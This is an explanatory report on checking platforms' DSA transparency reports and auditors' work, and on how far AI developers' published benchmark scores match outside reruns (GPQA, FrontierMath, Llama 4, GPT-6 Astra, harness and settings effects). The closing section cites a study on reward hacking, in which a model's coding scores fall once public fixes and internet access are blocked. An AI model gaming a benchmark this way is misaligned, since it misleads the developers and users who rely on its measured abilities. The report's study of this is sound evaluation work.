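X may have improved its transparency reports between the two audits, but BDO also tested them only lightly. It asked X about its report on content moderation, inspected the published version and noted that it contained the required types of information. None of the 11 procedures BDO listed compares a published number with X's moderation records. None addresses the accuracy and error rates of automated moderation either, although the law requires that information and FTI had found it lacking. BDO's positive conclusion is therefore good evidence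 that X published most of the required information, but weak evidence that the numbers were right.

Both auditors also approved the way X filed its statements of reasons. FTI found that X had a process for submitting them without personal data. But during the first months of FTI's audit period, X filed statements at only about an eighth of the daily rate of moderation actions in its transparency report. The exemption for commercial spam might explain part of the gap, since X attributed most of its account suspensions to manipulation and spam. It would not explain why X described nearly every decision it filed as made without software.

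BDO examined an automated job meant to update the database every hour and inspected statements that it considered prompt. Yet in the six months after BDO's audit period, X was the slowest to file of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues compared. X's system may have broken down after June 2025. However, X filed statements only for illegal content both in 2023 and in late 2025, so it probably omitted statements about other content during BDO's audit period too.

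A critical auditor can also miss problems. FTI concluded that X's advertising archive contained the information required by law, and that X met its duty to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data and X had obstructed researchers' access. The Commission had more time and legal authority than FTI, and may have read the law more strictly.

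### Obligations under investigation

BDO's decision not to conclude on matters under investigation followed a common practice. BDO, Deloitte, EY and KPMG belong to the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. According to Albert, the group advised its members to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating the same obligation. Deloitte, EY and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI, which does not belong to the group, gave conclusions on X's risk management despite an open investigation.

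Audits can leave out the duties behind the records that researchers use to check platforms' figures. Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY left out 14 provisions when it audited Facebook, including the duties to give users statements of reasons and to file those statements in the Transparency Database. Researchers had found that Facebook reported extensive automated removal but filed no statements describing a decision as fully automated. EY had the access needed to examine that contradiction, but it gave no conclusion on either duty.

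EY said it could not obtain enough evidence for an opinion, even though Meta had cooperated fully, because the Commission's investigation might produce significant contrary evidence. BDO added that it had not received enough documents explaining the reasons and criteria behind the Commission's proceedings against X. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

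Holznagel rejects the practice because Article 37 contains no exception for matters under investigation. Protecting sensitive information would justify blacking out parts of the published report, but not skipping the audit. He also argues that an open investigation should count as a reason for doubt, and the audit rules require auditors to carry out tests when they have reasonable doubts.

The European Commission's regulation partly supports each side. It allows auditors to reach no conclusion if they explain why, but it does not list an investigation as a sufficient reason. The auditors' argument is most persuasive for open-ended duties, such as the duty to take "reasonable" measures against systemic risks, because the Commission may still be deciding what "reasonable" means. It is much less persuasive for the filing of statements, because an auditor can trace a sample of removals to the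 database without knowing what evidence the Commission holds.

Even when auditors reach a conclusion, it may rest on the platform's own reading of the law. EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and its reports set out Meta's definitions of terms such as "promptly". BDO assessed whether X enforced its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and defined that phrase as acting in accordance with X's policies, so X could fail only by breaking them. If auditors also accepted each platform's definition of "automated", two platforms could count the same kind of decision differently and both receive a positive conclusion.

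Holznagel also criticises the auditors for testing too little. For instance, EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of notices. EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of platforms' algorithmic systems. This makes it hard to treat their audits as confirming the error rates platforms publish for automated moderation.

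### Rebuilding the statements from platform data

The Verification Process that Tessa and colleagues proposed would examine moderation decisions more systematically than these audits did. It has five steps:

1. Obtain from the platform all the content it moderated in a chosen period. Metadata such as visibility status, violation category and creation date identify the relevant items.
2. Use AI tools for text and images to classify each item by type of violation, such as hate speech or nudity.
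3. Extract the other details from the metadata, including timestamps, the type of content and the platform's own annotations.
4. Use this information to rebuild the statement of reasons that each decision should have produced.
5. Compare the rebuilt statements with those in the Transparency Database for the same period, and flag the differences for review.

For the Portuguese comment, the process would produce a statement recording the removal of a text for cyber violence from 4 September. If the database had no such statement, the checker would have found a missing record. If the database had a statement describing the comment as spam, the checker would have found a probable misdescription, and a person could read the comment to decide whether the description was wrong.

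Only part of the rebuilt statement would be independent of the platform. The AI tools judge afresh what kind of violation the content contains, but the date of the restriction and the role of software in the decision come from the platform's metadata and cannot be inferred from the comment. If X's internal records wrongly marked every decision as manual, the rebuilt statements would repeat the error. The process also requires the platform to have kept the removed content.

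Errors by the AI tools could outnumber the errors the checker is looking for. Suppose a platform files a million statements and gives the wrong category in 5,000 of them (0.5 per cent). If the AI tools misclassify 5 per cent of the items, they will produce around 50,000 false alarms. People would need to review a random sample of the flagged items to estimate how many were the platform's mistakes. Missing statements are easier to find because the checker only has to match decisions with records.

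No published study appears to have carried out the process. Tessa and colleagues describe how it could work but do not report a trial. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviews earlier research on the database. That research examined whether platforms complied with their reporting duties, how informative their statements were and whether they met the minimum technical requirements. None of the work the paper describes rebuilt statements from a platform's internal data.

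Regulators are better placed than researchers to try the Verification Process. Researchers can obtain internal data only to study systemic risks or the measures against them. Article 40(1) of the DSA lets the Commission and national coordinators demand any data they need to monitor compliance. However, both of X's auditors recorded that X had received no such request. The Commission has used other powers to send platforms 58 requests for information, but KPMG ranked transparency reporting eighth of nine subjects by how often it came up in them. KPMG suggests that the Transparency Database reduces the need to ask. The database can do that only if it is reliable, which the Verification Process would test.

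### Access under Article 40

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Vetted researchers can apply for internal data through a national coordinator, as the Verification Process would require. Under Article 40(12), a wider group that includes non-profit organisations can ask platforms directly for public data, such as posts and their view counts, in a form suited to analysis.

Researchers could make little use of the route to internal data until late 2025. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. In the second round of audits, KPMG found that platforms had prepared policies and procedures for researchers' requests but had received none during the audit period. Auditors did not test these obligations for about half of the services. They reached no negative conclusions on Article 40, but this is weak evidence of how platforms respond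 to real requests.

The Commission has since opened an online portal where researchers, platforms and coordinators exchange information about applications. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that the new rules will shape the third round of audits, which covers 2025 and 2026. That round should provide the first audit evidence on how platforms handle requests for internal data.

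Researchers have more experience with public data, much of it discouraging. Tessa and colleagues reported in mid-2025 that application forms were hard to find and unclear, and that platforms set overly restrictive conditions and gave slow, vague replies. The data often came without adequate documentation, so researchers could not be sure what was included. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to give researchers adequate access to public data. It fined X in December. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) still describes centralised platforms as "walled gardens" that are restricting access further.

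### Cases from outside the audits

Even when a platform shares data, the data may be incomplete. From 2020 Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how its users viewed and shared web links. In September 2021 *The New York Times* reported that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had found a serious fault in it. The dataset omitted about half of Facebook's US users, although Facebook had told researchers that it covered all of them. The missing users were those who had not engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their political leanings. Facebook apologised and attributed the omission to a technical error.

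Giglietto found the fault by comparing the dataset with a report that Facebook had recently published on its most widely viewed content. He was independent of the company, but both records came from Facebook, so this was a consistency check. The check worked because Facebook had produced the two records separately and only one contained the error. Internal data that platforms supply for the Verification Process could have similar gaps.

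In 2019, Germany fined Facebook in a case that relied on evidence the company had not compiled. Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to publish half-yearly figures on complaints about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported 1,704 items of content that users had complained about, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, announced the €2 million fine on 2 July 2019.

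Facebook's report counted complaints that users made through a hard-to-find form for the German law, but left out those made through the ordinary reporting function beside each post. The Office concluded that the published number was therefore incomplete. Facebook replied that its report complied with the law and that the law was unclear.

The independent evidence was the design of Facebook's website, which officials could inspect for themselves. It showed that Facebook had left out a whole channel of complaints, but it did not provide the correct total. The much higher figures from other companies were a reason for suspicion but not proof, since those companies might have counted differently.

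Outsiders can also create their own records. According to Holznagel, testers submitted notices to platforms under the same German law and observed the responses. Someone who submits 500 notices knows when they sent them and how the platform replied. If the platform then reports only 300 notices of that kind for the period, its figure must be wrong or based on a narrower definition. The test gives only a minimum for the true total, because the tester does not know how many notices other people sent.

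Removal speed can be tested in a similar way, but research often relies on platforms' own dates. Truong and colleagues (2025) used data from the Transparency Database to simulate how illegal posts spread on a social network, and found that removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw them. Their study estimates the harm that delays cause, but does not test whether platforms report those delays correctly.

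A researcher could test the dates independently by collecting new posts as they appear and checking them every hour until some disappear. This method would be well suited to testing X's claim that it dealt with practically all illegal content on the day it appeared. The researcher would still need a way to exclude posts that users deleted themselves, and could observe only public content.

This kind of collection is easier on Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol that lets outsiders gather data without the company's permission. One public dataset covers more than 4 million accounts and 235 million posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* describes such networks as easier to audit than centralised ones. Moderation services on Bluesky attach labels to posts and accounts, and researchers can collect these directly. They can then count the labelled posts and read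 them, which the Transparency Database does not allow for any large platform.

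## AI benchmark scores that outsiders have run again

Outsiders can check a developer's benchmark score by running the test again. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, compared the scores reported for eight leading developers' models on one science benchmark with results from its own runs. This is the closest AI equivalent to the study of eight platforms' harmonised reports.

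### Eight developers on one science test

The benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports on its results page *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that experts with doctorates answer 65 per cent correctly, while skilled non-experts answer only 34 per cent correctly, even with web access.

For each developer, Epoch chose the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that Epoch had also tested. It took most of the developers' figures from release papers, blog posts and model documentation.

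| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
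| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Mistral had published no GPQA result for this model, so Epoch used a score from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

Epoch's score for GPT-5 has a standard error of 2.2 points. If Epoch repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about two-thirds of the scores would fall within 2.2 points of the model's true average, and about 95 per cent within 4.3 points.

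To judge each gap, Epoch used a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error. For GPT-5:

*z = (85.7 − 84.5) ÷ 2.2 = 0.55*

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. That probability is 59 per cent for GPT-5. Even for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, which have the largest gaps, it is 32 per cent.

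Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers were raising scores by asking a model each question many times and submitting its most common answer without disclosing it.

### How large a gap the test could miss

A test that finds no significant gap is reassuring only if it would have detected a gap large enough to matter. Epoch's calculation treats only its own score as uncertain, so for GPT-5 any gap above 4.3 points (1.96 × 2.2) would count as significant. But OpenAI's score also contains chance error. If each score has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the standard error of the gap is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points, and only a gap above about 6 points would be significant. The test would then detect a 3-point inflation of a developer's score only about one time in six.

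That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because OpenAI and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions. Luck in the choice of questions affects both scores alike, so the only chance variation in the gap comes from the model answering differently from one run to the next. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. A single run with a score of 84.5 per cent has a standard error of 2.6 points, and averaging 16 runs would lower it only to about the 2.2 points that Epoch gives. This small reduction implies that varying answers add only about 1.4 points of error to a single run. If OpenAI ran the test once, with the same settings as Epoch, a gap of about 3 points would be detectable. GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points could still easily be due to chance.

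Comparing individual answers can reveal more than comparing totals, but it requires both testers' records. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three models on 14 benchmarks, using records published by HELM, a Stanford University evaluation project. On one benchmark, HELM's records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, all marked zero, which the total score alone would not have shown. The new run produced real answers and a low but non-zero score.

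A bias too small to detect in any one developer's score might still show up across all eight. Six of the eight gaps favour the developer, and the mean gap is about 0.7 points, but neither result would be unusual if there were no bias. Eight coin tosses produce six or more heads 14 per cent of the time, and the standard error of the mean gap is about 1 point even if only Epoch's scores contain chance error. Without Mistral's score, six of seven gaps favour the developer and the mean rises to 1.1 points. This suggests bias more strongly, but seven scores are too few to rule out chance.

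The result also depends on which models are compared. Epoch compared one per developer, and its own records show a much larger gap for a model it left out. Anthropic claimed 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55 per cent, with an error of 3 points, so the gap is more than three times the error. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings, but could not identify which ones because testers often do not publish their prompts.

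Outside testers also disagree with one another. Google published scores of 82.8 and 86.4 per cent for two Gemini models. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported scores 3 to 4 points lower and said Artificial Analysis listed similarly low ones. Epoch's own run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the 86.4 per cent score, came out only 1.6 points below Google's figure. Someone checking Google's figures against a single outside score could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the tester.

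### Wider comparisons from 2026

GPQA Diamond scores have since approached the maximum, and developers' and outsiders' results still agree closely. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.0 per cent for the model, which the company released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3 and 96.1 per cent at two levels of reasoning effort, the amount of computation the model may use before it answers.

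The launch post also gives Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3 per cent, the same figure Artificial Analysis measured. The match may not be independent confirmation, since OpenAI could have copied the number. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the rival models under a common setup, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

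A larger comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), matched 194 pairs of developer and outside scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the average gap across 194 pairs, but differences in test settings can, because they do not average out if developers consistently choose settings that suit their models. The matching may also have introduced errors. Donahue used a language model to decide which names in three databases referred to the same model and benchmark. SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's account of its methods, reports an audit that found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of model versions. If the developer's score for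 a reasoning version is paired with an outside score for the ordinary version, a gap appears even if both scores are correct.

The same account describes a gap of 0.2 points, for a Chinese model on GPQA Diamond, as typical of the overall average, but that average is 5.0 points. The 0.2-point gap is close to what Epoch found on that benchmark. Epoch's and Donahue's results could both be right, because scores on a short multiple-choice test may be easier to reproduce than scores on tasks where the model uses tools over many steps.

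Most scores have no second measurement. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark. That party was often an independent tester rather than the developer.

Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues applied this threshold to every benchmark without allowing for chance, so differences on a benchmark with few tasks could easily exceed it. The share also depends heavily on which results one counts. Among all combinations with more than one reporting party, 7.2 per cent exceeded the threshold.

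The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compared a developer's claims with its own results when it tested DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. However, CAISI used a different set of benchmarks, some of them not public. DeepSeek could have reported every score correctly and still made its model look stronger by choosing tests on which it did well. To check the reported scores, CAISI would have had to rerun DeepSeek's benchmarks.

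### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a repeated benchmark, in 2024 and 2025, concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created. In December 2024, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, introduced the model o3 in a livestream. He said that existing models solved less than 2 per cent of FrontierMath, and that OpenAI had got over 25 per cent internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had used a great deal of computation on each problem.

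After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured its score at about 10 per cent, some 15 points below the score OpenAI had reported. Chance cannot account for this gap, because its standard error would have been about 4 points even if each test had used only 150 problems.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives several reasons for the gap. OpenAI's internal version probably used more computation than the released one. Epoch used a newer edition of the problem set and noted that its test setup probably differed from OpenAI's. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed.

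OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch's result, so the company had not hidden the lower score. But the figure it emphasised described a system that its customers could not buy. How much each difference contributed to the gap between the scores is unknown. Outsiders could test only the released model, so Epoch's result measures that model's performance under Epoch's conditions and does not test the claim of 25 per cent.

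Epoch AI was not a wholly independent tester. It acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and commissioned its 300 core problems, and that Epoch had not communicated this relationship clearly enough. Crouse points out in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI also owns the content. The relationship gives some reason to doubt a result that favours OpenAI, but Epoch's result was unfavourable to OpenAI.

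Repeating a test also does not correct errors in the test itself. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected second version of FrontierMath after its own audit found errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, a guide to reading benchmark scores. If the answer key is wrong, two testers will both mark a correct answer as a mistake, so their scores can agree perfectly and still be a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

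### Llama 4 and its different versions

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with strong benchmark results. One of them came from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. According to Skila AI's *Meta's Llama 4 Topped Every Benchmark* (2026), Meta's entry scored 1417 and took second place, but the version that developers could download ranked 32nd.

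Meta's announcement had called the LMArena entry an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have learned that it was not the ordinary model, but anyone who saw only the rating would have assumed that it applied to the model Meta was releasing.

Outside testers also ran Llama 4 on other benchmarks, and many got results that did not match Meta's, as Briefly's *Yann LeCun* recounts. Meta denied that it had inflated its scores by publishing results from an internal version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, attributed the differences to the cloud services through which people ran the model, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. That was a plausible explanation for some of the results, because a model can perform worse than it should if a cloud company makes mistakes when installing it.

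Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later contradicted the denial. He told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the scores.

Combining scores from different versions of a model misleads readers even if every score is real. In an invented example, one version scores 80 per cent in coding and 60 per cent in conversation, while another scores 65 and 78 per cent. If the developer reports 80 per cent for coding and 78 per cent for conversation, neither version achieved both scores. An outsider who tests the first version will confirm the coding score but find a conversation score 18 percentage points lower than reported.

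A check on a single benchmark can therefore miss the practice. In Epoch's comparison, Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's. That was the largest gap in any developer's favour, but it was only one standard error.

LeCun's remark is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to reproduce a score, because he was a senior person at Meta describing what the team had done. However, he was leaving to found his own company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an interview highly critical of Meta's AI work. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say which versions produced which scores. Settling that would require Meta's test records, including the checkpoint used for each benchmark.

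### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 pm US Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. An internet archive saved copies of the page during those hours. Forlini (2026) compared the copies in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, an article for the magazine *Fortune*, and found that several scores had changed.

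One was the rate at which Astra hallucinated, or made false statements, on an internal OpenAI benchmark. It was 4.2 per cent in the archived copies from 2:23 pm to 3:11 pm. By 5:20 pm it was 2 per cent, and by the following evening it was 4.2 per cent again. Other changes affected GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and the Claude models of its competitor Anthropic:

| Score | First version | Changed to | Later copy of the post |
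|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June to August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
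| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Coding (Terminal-Bench), Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

The temporary changes to the FrontierMath scores made Astra's lead look larger, because its own score stayed at 97.6 per cent. But five of the eight changes in the table did not last. Of the three that did, one raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and two raised Anthropic's scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points, which hardly supports the idea that OpenAI revised the post to improve Astra's standing. Many people may still have read the version that showed a larger lead for Astra, because it was online when the post became widely available.

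OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold (or harness) and the run. It said it had made corrections so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform.

Chance could explain some of the changes. The FrontierMath percentages in the post fit a set of 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 percentage points. If so, Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8 to 78 per cent means that it solved 32 problems instead of 36. But it's not clear that anyone ran the test again. Forlini writes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so it may have switched to an entry with different settings or copied a number wrongly. HealthBench Professional is an exception, as OpenAI states in a footnote that it tested the Claude models on that benchmark itself.

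Noise is a less convincing explanation for the changes in the hallucination rates, which fell by 2.2 and 2.8 points and then returned exactly to their original values. This looks more like a switch between two sets of results than two new measurements. Outsiders cannot test either explanation because the benchmark is internal. Anka Reuel, one of the researchers behind *Evaluation Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card does not give the number of test items. Outsiders would need that number to calculate a standard error.

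OpenAI gave two conflicting explanations for Sol's scores on ExploitBench. This version of the benchmark tests whether a model can exploit 20 recent flaws in browser software. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it might return Sol's score from 11.5 to 5.5 per cent because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. But in a footnote to the later copy of the post, OpenAI called the lower figure unrealistic, attributing it to a limit of 300 turns that real customers would not face. It added that Sol scored 11.5 per cent at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra scored 39 per cent, which is about seven times Sol's lower score but only about three and a half times its higher one.

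#### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

A draft of OpenAI's post that the press received listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6 per cent, but the published post listed it as 99.9 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and models score well by solving them in few moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, also tested Astra, so readers can compare OpenAI's figures with an outside record.

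ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
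|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These results suggest that the draft and the published post differ because they report runs at different effort levels. The 98.6 per cent matches the run at maximum effort, and the 99.9 per cent matches the run at high effort. OpenAI states at the foot of the post that it reports the best score at any effort level, which favours lucky runs. Astra's six scores in the Provider Adapter harness average 98.3 per cent and do not rise consistently with effort.

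The comparison with other models is more misleading. OpenAI's post places Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under that harness. Astra scores far higher than Sol either way, but the harness accounts for much of the gap in OpenAI's post. TNW acknowledged that it had repeated the unequal comparison in its own launch coverage.

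OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its post that Astra used a different harness with two changed settings, but did not say there that Sol's score of 7.8 per cent came without them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already reported that these settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The 38.3 per cent is not directly comparable with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different set of games, but it indicates that 7.8 per cent greatly understates what Sol could do with OpenAI's harness.

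OpenAI argues that its own harness is the fairer test because it resembles the products people use. ARC Prize considers the standard harness better for comparing developers because every model runs under the same conditions. But it accepts that the Provider Adapter harness is useful for measuring how well a model works with its developer's tools, and it now publishes both scores with labels.

#### What the archived copies could prove

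An archived copy is good evidence of what OpenAI's page contained at a particular time, because the company cannot edit the copy afterwards. Several copies show the order of the changes, but not exactly when each one happened or whether other numbers appeared briefly in between. The copies do not include the model's answers, so they cannot show whether OpenAI reran a test, corrected a typing error or chose a different result from several it already had. Comparing them can show whether OpenAI's own statements are consistent, but not which number was right.

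The archived copies are consistent with two explanations. Reuel and Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, considers late changes normal, because the checkpoint, settings and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch.

Chen wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score. The EU already requires this of platforms that correct a transparency report. OpenAI (2026) does something similar in its system card for Astra, which has a dated change log. In the 22 September entry, OpenAI reports that it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

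## How far honest results can differ

Several groups have measured how much chance and settings affect a model's score, usually by changing one setting and keeping the rest fixed. Some settings barely affect the score, while others change it by more than 30 percentage points.

### Prompt wording, temperature and chance

Epoch AI compared four software libraries that testers use to run GPQA Diamond. All four contain the same questions, but their prompts differ. One includes instructions to think step by step and finish with a line in a fixed format, while another calls only for the letter of the final answer. The default temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses its words, ranges from 0 to 1 across the libraries.

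Epoch then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. Any effect of the prompt was therefore too small to detect with 198 questions.

Chance also affects scores on agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The benchmark has 500 tasks in which a model repairs real faults in open-source software. Scores from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and some variation remained even at temperature 0. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise if the developer ran each model only once.

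### Harness and tools

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected more such cases in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in the standard harness. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another.

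An agent can perform better with fewer tools. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and its success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

They argue that when leading models have similar abilities, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. But they selected published cases to support that position, so their examples show how large the effect can be, not how large it usually is. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a smaller effect in a controlled experiment. They ran two models in three harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks:

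| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% |

The largest gap is eight points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 18, so the experiment does not rule out a larger effect. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same general instructions and the same 15-minute limit, which removed some of the differences that testers would face in practice. Token use differed far more than scores, and OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (tokens are the word fragments that models process and customers pay for). A tester who set a tight token limit might therefore see a much larger gap in scores.

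Small tests can exaggerate the harness's effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports runs on 15 customer-service tasks from the tau-bench benchmark. Changing one harness option lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 67 to 40 per cent, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers repeated a Claude Sonnet 4.6 run with identical settings, the model solved 13 tasks instead of 11, so chance alone produced a change half as large.

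The harness can also change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale where values near 1 mean close agreement. The value was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. Both estimates are uncertain, but their intervals (0.63 to 0.95 and 0.004 to 0.58) do not overlap. A developer's claim to have beaten a rival therefore depends much more on the harness on some benchmarks than on others.

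Developers can tune a harness to their own model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that developers' scores for Claude and Gemini models were 2 to 4 per cent higher than the best results from open-source harnesses. The survey attributes the difference to choices such as prompt design, extra computation and selecting the best of several candidate answers. Such choices could explain much of the five-point average gap that Donahue found between developers' scores and outsiders'.

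### Reasoning effort and repeated attempts

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, tested Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports the scores in two environments. The strict one removed each project's change history and blocked most internet access, because the bugs in this benchmark were fixed long ago and the fixes are public.

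| Reasoning effort | Standard environment | Strict environment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Medium | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| High | 83.1% | 79.3% |
| Extra high | 88.9% | 80.7% |
| Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |

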